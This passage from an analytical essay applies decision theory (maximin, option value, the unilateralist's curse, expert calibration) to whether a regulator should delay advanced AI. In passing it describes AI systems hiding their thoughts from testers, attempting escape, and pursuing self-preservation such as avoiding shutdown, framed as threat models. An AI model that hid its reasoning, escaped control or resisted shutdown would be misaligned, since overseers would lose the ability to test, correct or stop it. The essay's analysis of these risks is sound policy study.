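The best-known objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1975 reply to the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi imagined a man in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that he can take only if he flies. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job. If the man followed maximin, he would therefore have to stay in New York however safe the flight was, and he could never cross a street.

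This is a strong objection to Tokson's strategy if "worst case" means the worst possible outcome. On that reading, the regulator would have to hold back even if all three experts put the risk at one in a billion, and Tokson avoids this only by requiring the risk to be nontrivial. The objection is much weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, because they judge an option by its worst credible probability. Suppose the new job is worth 1 and dying is worth -100,000. If one flight in 10 million crashes, flying has an expected value of 0.99. If the most pessimistic credible estimate were one in a million, the expected value would be 0.90, and the man would still go to Chicago.

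That defence works for flying because the credible estimates are all tiny. With AI, where they run from 0.1% to 50%, the maxmin rule lets the most pessimistic expert decide, even if 997 optimists are added to the panel. In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents to the first question answered 10% or more. If researchers' answers about a particular AI system were distributed the same way, more than 99% of random ten-person panels would include at least one estimate that high, and the regulator would almost always hold back.

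She can avoid this by deciding that some experts are not credible, but her choice then depends entirely on that decision. If she removes the pessimist from the set, the worst expected value becomes 0.80 and she goes ahead. Gilboa and colleagues compare the choice of credible probabilities with a statistician's choice of how strict a test to use, and call it "ultimately a subjective matter". They also point out that in the original theorem the set C comes from a person's own choices, so it need not match any list of experts. The maxmin rule therefore moves the dispute between pessimists and optimists from how likely a catastrophe is to whose estimate belongs on the list. The burden-of-proof version could help, since investigating the pessimist's reasons is a fairer way to decide than looking at the number.

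A further problem arises when the regulator expects to learn something later. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate it with climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Sensitivity may be low, medium or high. The experts agree on a one-in-three chance that it is low, but have no idea how to divide the remaining two-thirds between medium and high. Policy A works if sensitivity is low or high, and policy B works if it is medium or high. A's chance of working could be as low as one in three, while B's is two in three, so a government that follows the maxmin rule chooses B.

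Now suppose the government will soon find out whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies succeed. If it isn't, the worst-case chance of success is still one in three for A but falls to zero for B, because the probability of low sensitivity could then be as high as one. The government would then prefer A. So it chose B even though it knew from the start that no finding could make B look better than A.

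Bastianello and colleagues repair the rule by adding imaginary experts to the panel. Each combines one real expert's forecast of the news with the conclusions that other real experts would draw from it. The government then prefers A throughout, but the added experts can also lead it to go against all the real ones. Policy C pays off only if sensitivity is low, so every real expert thinks B is twice as likely to pay off as C. Across the larger panel, the lowest probability of paying off is zero for B and one in nine for C, so the government chooses C. Bastianello and colleagues regard this as a proper response to greater ambiguity, but a regulator would find the choice hard to defend to her own advisers. She would avoid both problems by using one pooled probability and updating it correctly.

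### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defended it only when three conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes that the person could hardly accept. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to work out when the precautionary principle is reasonable. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the first two conditions, since he knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a great deal about the better job.

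AI comes close to meeting the condition that no probability can be trusted, and much of the argument that it does comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions. If they are right that the estimates are little better than guesses, the regulator can use neither a low estimate to justify going ahead nor a high one to justify stopping. She still wouldn't need maximin if she were confident that the risk was above her threshold, or confident that it was below, even without an exact figure.

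Human extinction is an outcome people could hardly accept. But this condition favors the cautious option only if that option avoids such outcomes, which depends on what other developers do and what other disasters AI might have prevented.

It is harder to judge whether the threat is realistic. Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability of at least 5%, which is far more support than alien landings would get. This condition is in some tension with the one about probabilities, because the estimates have to be too poor for calculating expected value but good enough to separate real threats from fanciful ones. Both conditions can be met if the regulator judges realism without requiring a numerical probability. She might instead require a mechanism that experts can describe and have tried to refute, and whose early steps they can test.

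The condition about gains is the most doubtful. In Jones's model, people who are already rich should risk little to become richer, but much more if AI would also lengthen their lives. Someone with an incurable disease may care more about what AI could add to medicine than about anything caution can guarantee. People in poor countries also have much more to gain from growth than Jones's average consumer.

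The answer therefore depends on which decision the regulator faces. If she delays one AI system for six months while existing systems stay in use, people lose little and can probably have most of the benefit later, so maximin is a reasonable guide provided the delay lowers the risk. A permanent ban on all advanced AI would give up every medical advance that depended on it. Those gains are too important to ignore, so she would have to weigh them against the risk even without a reliable probability.

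## Irreversible harm, learning and competing developers

A six-month delay is worth more if the regulator learns something in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. If a power company floods a valley this year, it can't undo the loss, but if it waits, it can still flood the valley next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while evidence arrives "option value".

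Suppose the regulator puts the probability of catastrophe at 4%, with the same stakes as before (a benefit of 1 and a loss of 19). Going ahead has an expected value of +0.20, so by the 5% threshold she should approve the system. But she could also wait a year while testers examine it, which would use up a tenth of the benefit. If the system is dangerous, the testers have an 80% chance of finding out, and they never condemn a safe one. She will release it next year unless they find a danger. There are three ways this can turn out:

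- There is a 96% chance that the system is safe and brings a benefit of 0.9, which contributes +0.864.
- There is a 3.2% chance that it is dangerous and the testers catch it, which contributes 0.
- There is a 0.8% chance that it is dangerous and they miss it, which contributes −0.152.

Waiting is therefore worth 0.71, although going ahead at once was already a good bet. Without the test, a year's wait would be worth only 0.10, so the only reason to delay is what the testers might find. Waiting is the better choice as long as the testers have at least a 13% chance of catching a dangerous system, so they don't have to be very good.

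| Probability of catastrophe | Go ahead now | Wait and test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.98 | +0.90 | Go ahead now |
| 1% | +0.80 | +0.85 | Wait and test |
| 4% | +0.20 | +0.71 | Wait and test |
| 17% | −2.4 | +0.10 | Wait and test |
| 50% | −9 | 0 | Hold back whatever the test finds |

Waiting has the highest expected value for any probability between about 0.65% and 19%. That range includes the median, the geometric mean of odds and the linear pool of the original three experts' probabilities, so the regulator no longer has to choose among these averages. She can justify waiting by expected value alone, without maxmin or any other special rule.

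The test is useless to someone who is already sure enough either way. For someone who starts at 50%, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 17%, which is still too high. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* reaches a similar conclusion in a two-period model, where decision-makers with an intermediate degree of optimism apply the precautionary principle most often. They also apply it more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty.

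### When more uncertainty justifies more caution

More uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait longer. Uncertainty that nobody can reduce in time has no option value, and even the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied people who use something that may cause damage later, and who will learn more about the damage before deciding how much to use next.

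Two effects pull against each other. People who expect to learn more can cut back later if the news is bad, so they have less reason to cut back now. But their future welfare will also depend more on the news, and people who save for an uncertain future will want to use less now as a reserve. In the model, the prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′),

where u is the welfare people get from consumption. The left side measures "prudence", which is how much more people save when the future becomes riskier. The bracket on the right measures their aversion to risk.

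For the kind of welfare function Jones used in his AI models, this condition holds only when γ is below 1. All the values in his main model were above 1, so for harm that builds up gradually with use, the prospect of better science would be a reason for slightly less caution today. Irreversibility is a reason for more caution, because people cannot cut back later if they can't undo what they have done. Gollier and Treich accept that this effect supports keeping options open, but they think the general rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak basis in economics.

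### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to a whole economy. Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has switched may then be unable to switch back. An industry should therefore adopt the new technology only when

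extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with it).

Here μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which disaster occurs if the technology is that kind, and η is the chance that the industry cannot go back. Every year without a disaster lowers μ.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, but by their formula only about 3% of industries should have switched to the technology. After 40 years, μ is about 3%, and more than three-quarters of industries should have switched.

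Those figures are for a technology that grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. This is because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so risk aversion doesn't explain the delay. Private firms adopt too early because they don't bear all of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing them or keeping the technology out of the most hazardous industries until it has a safe record.

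In this model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that the planner learns at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

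Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ how much the second period counts compared with the first. If full use reveals any harm and people can then stop, its expected value is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. This is above zero when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39%. A planner who expected to learn nothing would stop at 25%. The table gives the best share of full use in the first period:

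| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 30%, people should use AI in the first period despite an expected loss, to find out whether it is worth having in the second, provided they can withdraw it. If they can't withdraw it, the optimist should slow down and a mild pessimist should try AI on a limited scale.

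Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", which works well for drugs and building materials. He thinks laboratories are less able to show how AI will affect people's behaviour once millions use it. His examples of harm are job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and people could still respond after any of these. If the first clear sign of danger were AI taking control, nobody could act on what they had learned. Limited use would help the regulator only if the danger she fears caused small failures before large ones. Fraud probably would, but experts disagree about whether loss of control would.

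### Evidence that comes too late

Irving doubts that the evidence will come in time. Before writing his essay, he worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He doesn't claim that his 50% is precise. He uses it to show that some of the most basic debates about AI safety are still unsettled, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now.

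According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI system would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He says companies already train for abilities close to these. Hiding thoughts affects the value of waiting most, because passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the system can conceal what it would do. If the regulator's testers had a 10% chance of catching a dangerous system, waiting would be worth 0.18, slightly less than going ahead at once.

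So Irving's argument weakens the case for waiting for test results. At his own estimate of 50%, the regulator should hold back anyway, so he doesn't need that case. At 4%, a pause would have to reduce the danger itself to be worthwhile. If a year of safety research cut the risk to 2%, waiting would be worth 0.50 even without any test. The argument does much more damage to the view that development should continue until there is clear evidence of danger, because that policy fails if the evidence arrives too late.

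*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to expect this. It points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People may also get used to escape attempts that become slightly more competent each time, until one succeeds. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also gives Irving some support, since its participants expected the evidence due by 2030 to do little to settle their disagreement.

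A regulator can learn from a failed test while experts are still arguing about it. Because acting too early and acting too late are both dangerous, *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments now build the capacity to govern AI, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. A regulator that already has trained staff and the legal power to halt a release can use evidence that arrives late.

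### When any one developer can go ahead

A regulator's caution achieves little if someone else can release the same system. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* that when several people can each act alone, someone acts more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good. This happens because the most optimistic person acts, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

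Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of n developers releases it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Developers able to release it | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 72 | 98% |

The last row uses a 2020 count of research programmes on human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites this count. The programmes were spread over 37 countries, and several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The 98% figure is too high for the most advanced systems, because few of these programmes could have built them. Developers also share evidence, and if they all relied on the same test, the chance would stay at 5% regardless of the number of developers.

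Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than her own estimate. A developer can correct for the curse by noticing that her decision matters only if all the others hold back. Suppose there are five developers, each right 95% of the time, and the system was initially as likely to be safe as dangerous. Her own favourable judgement multiplies the odds that it is safe by 19, but unfavourable judgements from the other four would divide them by 19⁴. The odds would then be 1 to 6,859, so she should hold back despite her own favourable judgement.

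Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages acting alone. Developers could follow it by discussing their reasons, voting, or deferring to the group's judgement. In the example, a majority vote among the five would lower the chance of releasing a dangerous system from 23% to about 0.1%.

Institutions often solve the unilateralist's curse without anyone thinking about it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He also notes that markets benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people think worthless. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent more broadly. But an entrepreneur who is wrong usually loses only her own and her investors'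 money. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when a technology is new, is weakly regulated, or carries a small risk of extreme harm, and he says future AI combines all three.

Developers also have selfish reasons to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race. If a rival is going to build the system anyway, a developer who waits faces the same catastrophe and loses the prize too. Because the developer faces the catastrophe either way, a larger possible loss does not slow the race, although it would normally make waiting more attractive.

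That reasoning assumes the rival will race whatever anyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is implausible to be certain of this, and that states can influence their rivals through deterrence and cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, the regulator should try to get others to wait with her, since what she learns in a year is of little use if a rival has released the system by then.

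### When doubters can block

If any one party can veto a project, the most pessimistic party decides for everyone. If 20 parties each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will block it. Armstrong recommends the opposite correction in this case, which is for people with a veto to raise their estimate of the benefits. A veto makes a difference only when everybody else approves, and their approval is evidence that the objector is wrong.

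The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Requiring that consensus would give doubters something close to a veto. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also calls for a ban and wants governments to act without waiting for another warning.

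Requiring consensus puts the burden-of-proof version of the argument into policy. The best defence of this requirement is that governments can lift a mistaken ban when the evidence improves, but nobody may be able to undo a mistaken release.

A requirement for broad consensus comes closer to a veto as the share of experts who must agree rises. If 18 out of 20 experts had to agree, the chance of wrongly blocking a safe system in the example would fall from 64% to about 8%. The most worried researchers in the 2023 survey were too few to prevent a 90% consensus on their own. But nearly half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so a consensus on safety would require many researchers with less extreme views to change their minds.

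Experts might never agree that the technology is safe. If Gans is right that people learn about some harms only through use, a ban would prevent the research that could justify lifting it. Supporters can answer that scientists could study weaker systems, but *Will there be warning shots?* doubts that any single observation of such systems will create expert consensus about danger, and consensus about safety seems unlikely to be easier. Requiring that consensus before lifting a ban could therefore make the ban permanent, even if nobody chose that outcome.

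Somebody would also have to choose which scientists' views count, and that choice could decide the result. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic companies from foreign ones. A leading AI company might welcome a rule that kept its competitors from catching up. The curse would also remain, because the least cautious developer might work in a country that had not joined the ban.

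The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) objects in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause might itself be irreversible. Investment drives much of current progress, and investors who lose confidence could be hard to win back. On this view, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low investment, and humanity might never build superintelligence. That outcome would, in wolajacy's view, be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

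If so, waiting would also remove an option, and the regulator would have to subtract that loss from the value of what she learned. But wolajacy also expects computer hardware to keep improving without the investment boom, which should make a later attempt cheaper. People alive today could lose a great deal from a long pause, but a later generation could still end it.

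## Whether pessimistic experts are well calibrated

The regulator can wait for a test, or set a low threshold, without thinking that pessimists are better judges than optimists. But under the belief version of the argument, she would move her own probability toward the pessimist's, and for that she needs a reason to think the pessimist is closer to the truth than she is. A high estimate doesn't give her that reason, and if she picked it because it was the highest, she has reason to suspect it is too high.

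### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose ten experts study the same evidence about the same risk, and each misreads it. None of them leans either way, so they are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and about two-thirds of them come within a factor of ten of the truth. (A statistician would say that their errors have a standard deviation of one factor of ten.) The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 35 times too high, because whoever gives it has probably made a large error in that direction. The more experts she consults, the worse this gets:

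| Number of experts | Highest estimate compared with the truth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times too high |
| 3 | 7 times too high |
| 10 | 35 times too high |
| 100 | 320 times too high |

If the true risk were 0.2%, the highest of ten estimates would be about 7%. A regulator who relied on that estimate and had a threshold of 5% would hold back a system that she should release. The lowest estimate would be too low by the same factor, so always relying on the calmest expert is just as bad. A milder preference for pessimists does much less harm. If she averaged the logarithms of all ten estimates but counted the most worried expert twice, her result would be only about 40% too high.

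*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint her, even if nobody exaggerated. The effect can be large in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the "winner's curse", the tendency of winning bidders to overpay, whose examples include the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids there totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

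The problem is worse if some experts tend to exaggerate, because picking the highest estimate then also favors the exaggerators. *Decision System Engineering* makes this point about bidders. Suppose nine of the ten experts are unbiased and the tenth tends to answer ten times too high. The tenth will give the highest estimate about a third of the time, instead of one time in ten.

The usual way to correct a noisy estimate is to move it toward what one would have expected without it. Suppose a regulator's starting guess is 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten, and an expert with errors of the same size says 10%. The regulator's best estimate is 1%, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If she has ten such experts and averages their estimates properly, she learns nothing more about the risk from knowing which one gave the highest figure.

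How much the bias matters depends on what a regulator wants the estimate for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, distinguishes between the aims of finding the best treatment and knowing how good it is. A regulator who uses the highest estimates to decide which dangers to investigate first may choose well even though the numbers are inflated, but she has to correct them before putting them into the formula for the threshold.

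This reasoning assumes that the experts have made random errors in judging the same evidence. It fails if they know different things. Suppose ten inspectors each check one floor of a building for fire, and nine find nothing but the tenth sees smoke. The tenth inspector's estimate of the chance of fire is the highest and the most accurate, so averaging it with the others would be a mistake.

One way to tell these cases apart is to have the experts share what they know. The other inspectors would change their minds once they heard about the smoke. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, discussion hardly moved either group, so the pessimists probably didn't know a decisive fact that the others lacked. If they have a different model of the world, the regulator should use the linear pool rather than adopt the pessimist's 50%, which would treat one model as certain.

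### Who studies the risk and who builds the technology

Experts on AI risk are self-selected. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to spend their careers studying it, while people who think the danger is small, or who stand to make money from AI, are more likely to build AI systems.

This can create a large gap between professions even if nobody learns anything at work. Take 1,000 young researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 50% and 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 5.9%. Suppose half of the worried group but only 5% of the others go into safety research. Safety researchers will then average about 27%, and everyone else 3.7%. An official who consulted only the safety researchers would get a figure more than four times the original group's average, while consulting only the other researchers would give a figure below that average.

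Selection explains why the specialists agree, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The 100 worried researchers may have been worried because they had understood a good argument. But the regulator can't treat agreement among safety researchers as independent confirmation, since people who disagreed would mostly have chosen other work.

The 2022 forecasting tournament also had selection effects, which Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. Their absence would have made superforecasters look more worried than they are. The most worried experts may have felt they had no time for an exercise that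 took around 50 hours, which would have made experts look calmer than they are. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups.

There is less evidence about the people who build AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. One would expect this pattern from selection, but the published averages are consistent with a sample of only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. They also don't show whether people joined industry because they were unworried or stopped worrying after they joined.

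Self-interest doesn't explain the answers very well either. The same industry respondents agreed least of any group that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 for the safety researchers. Some of the highest public risk estimates in 2026 also came from staff at the leading laboratories, who have more money at stake than almost anyone.

### Pessimism about volcanoes

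Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found that the tournament participants who were most worried about AI were also more worried about natural catastrophes. Participants had estimated the chance that, before 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance, while the third who were least worried gave it 0.01%. If pessimists had special insight into AI, one would expect them to be unusually worried about AI but to hold ordinary views about everything else.

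AI has almost no bearing on whether a volcano erupts, so Clancy infers that the experts, the superforecasters, or both have a general bias. He thinks the experts are more likely to have it. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have a reason to become experts on them, but he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about them should do well in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also learn from failed forecasts when they have been too optimistic, while experts on extinction may never get such feedback.

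That last point is weaker than it looks, because superforecasters get their feedback mostly from questions about the next few months or years, when dramatic changes are rare. Such feedback would correct excessive optimism about ordinary events, but it could also lead them to expect little change, which would mislead them if AI did cause dramatic changes.

Karger suggests the correlation could also arise because people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Whether an eruption kills a tenth of humanity depends partly on whether governments can keep people fed afterwards, and whether an AI accident becomes a catastrophe depends partly on how well they respond. Someone who expects institutions to fail will rationally give higher estimates for both. The correlation would then come from a real disagreement about society, and either side could be right. A third possibility is that some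 people rarely write a figure as small as 0.01%, which would fit the large effect of answer formats on estimates of extinction.

Even if Clancy is right that the pessimists are biased, the size of the correction depends on how the bias works. The more worried group's figure for natural disasters was 14 times the less worried group's. If pessimists multiply the odds of every catastrophe by 14, the regulator should reduce her pessimist's 50% to about 7%, which is still above the 5% threshold. If they add about 0.13 percentage points to everything, she should reduce it to 49.87%, a negligible correction. If instead the optimists are biased and divide all odds by 14, she should raise the optimist's 0.1% to 1.4%. Researchers could use the geological record of natural disasters to check which group's figure is closer to the truth, which would be better evidence than guesses about who is drawn to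 which career.

Clancy also relies on intersubjective accuracy, a measure of how well the tournament's participants predicted one another's forecasts. The fifth of experts who did this best estimated a 1.1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 32% for the fifth who did it worst. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. Clancy suggests that the people who predicted others well had understood the opposing arguments best.

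But a more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so this assumption alone could let someone with a typical view predict the others' views better than someone with an extreme view.

His third argument is about track records, and he admits that the evidence is thin. In one study, experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Adding up the middle of their ranges gives 2.75 expected attacks, and adding up the low ends gives 1.23. There was apparently one attack, which fits the low estimates better. But even if 2.75 had been right, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

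Clancy, whose subject is engineered pandemics, not AI, puts the chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong at roughly three in four. He also calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk about 143 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If each group's model is either right or wrong, giving the experts' model a quarter of the weight makes the expected risk about 36 times the superforecasters' figure. A regulator can therefore think the pessimists are probably mistaken and still derive most of her own risk estimate from theirs.

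### Whether optimists know the arguments

Field suspects ignorance on the other side. His survey covered 111 people, about a tenth of those he had emailed, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew nothing beyond the name. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

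People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

If he is right, the regulator has a good reason to trust pessimists more, because they have considered arguments that many optimists haven't. But there are two other explanations. Worried people may read about AI safety because they are worried. The terms also come from a community whose members mostly accept that the danger is real, so knowing the terms may partly be a sign of membership. Similarly, people who can explain what it means for Mars to be in the seventh house are more likely than others to believe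 in astrology, but most sceptics who learned astrological terms would stay sceptical.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A few very worried safety researchers could produce much of this correlation, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the fellowship that funded the survey.

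Field also had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on their opinions. Five minutes of reading is a poor test of what a year of study might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that optimists would change their minds if someone explained the problem to them. Neither does the large 2023 survey, in which researchers who had thought little about the subject were about as worried as the rest.

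The most concerned respondents had gaps in their knowledge too. They knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so an optimist could argue that they fear AI because they don't know how engineers build it. The survey supports that argument about as well as it supports Field's.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The best evidence about accuracy comes from the tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares participants' forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

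Both also underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

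On each question, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, since all of them happened because AI improved faster than expected. If they count as a single surprise, the odds in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the results were independent. Even the lower odds are a reason to trust the experts more on this subject.

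Forecasts of climate technology suggest a less flattering explanation, that experts may expect faster progress in whatever they study. This would have helped them with AI, but on climate technology both groups were too optimistic and the experts did worse. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high.

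The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to find out whose long-term estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the people who feared extinction predicted the next three years about as well as those who didn't.

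This is evidence against two simple explanations for the experts' pessimism. Excitable people who overestimated everything should have scored badly, and people who understood the world better than others should have scored well. The evidence isn't strong, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and many were easy to get right by assuming that little would change. A formula that predicted no change did better than the typical individual participant.

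Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would not show whether pessimistic experts are well calibrated about extinction. A forecaster estimating the probability of extinction has to judge how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether people will lose control of it, and whether everyone will die as a result. The benchmark questions test only the first of these judgements, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed almost exactly on that one. According to Karger, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

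If a catastrophe requires AI that capable, the groups' initial estimates of 0.1% and 25% imply that the sceptics saw about a 0.1% chance of such AI leading to a catastrophe, and the concerned group about a 28% chance. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after the kind of progress that forecasters can score, so a superforecaster who admitted being completely wrong about the mathematics olympiad could still keep the estimate of 0.1%.

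Superforecasters show signs of having learned from their mistakes about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP panellists' forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap.

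Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, they predicted the longest software task the best AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

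The superforecasters are still more optimistic than the experts. About 70% of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. The two groups now nearly agree about how much AI will change the world, but they disagree more about whether the change will be good.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One, again about AI progress, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with general, human-like intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of such tournaments, says that debates about the long term tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

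### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Instead of comparing groups, the regulator could look at what a particular pessimist has predicted before. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop and popularise the case that AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky had recently written as if this were virtually certain. Garfinkel thinks people should read his arguments but should give his probability no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He lists five cases in which he thinks Yudkowsky was dramatic and overconfident:

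- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would by default lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
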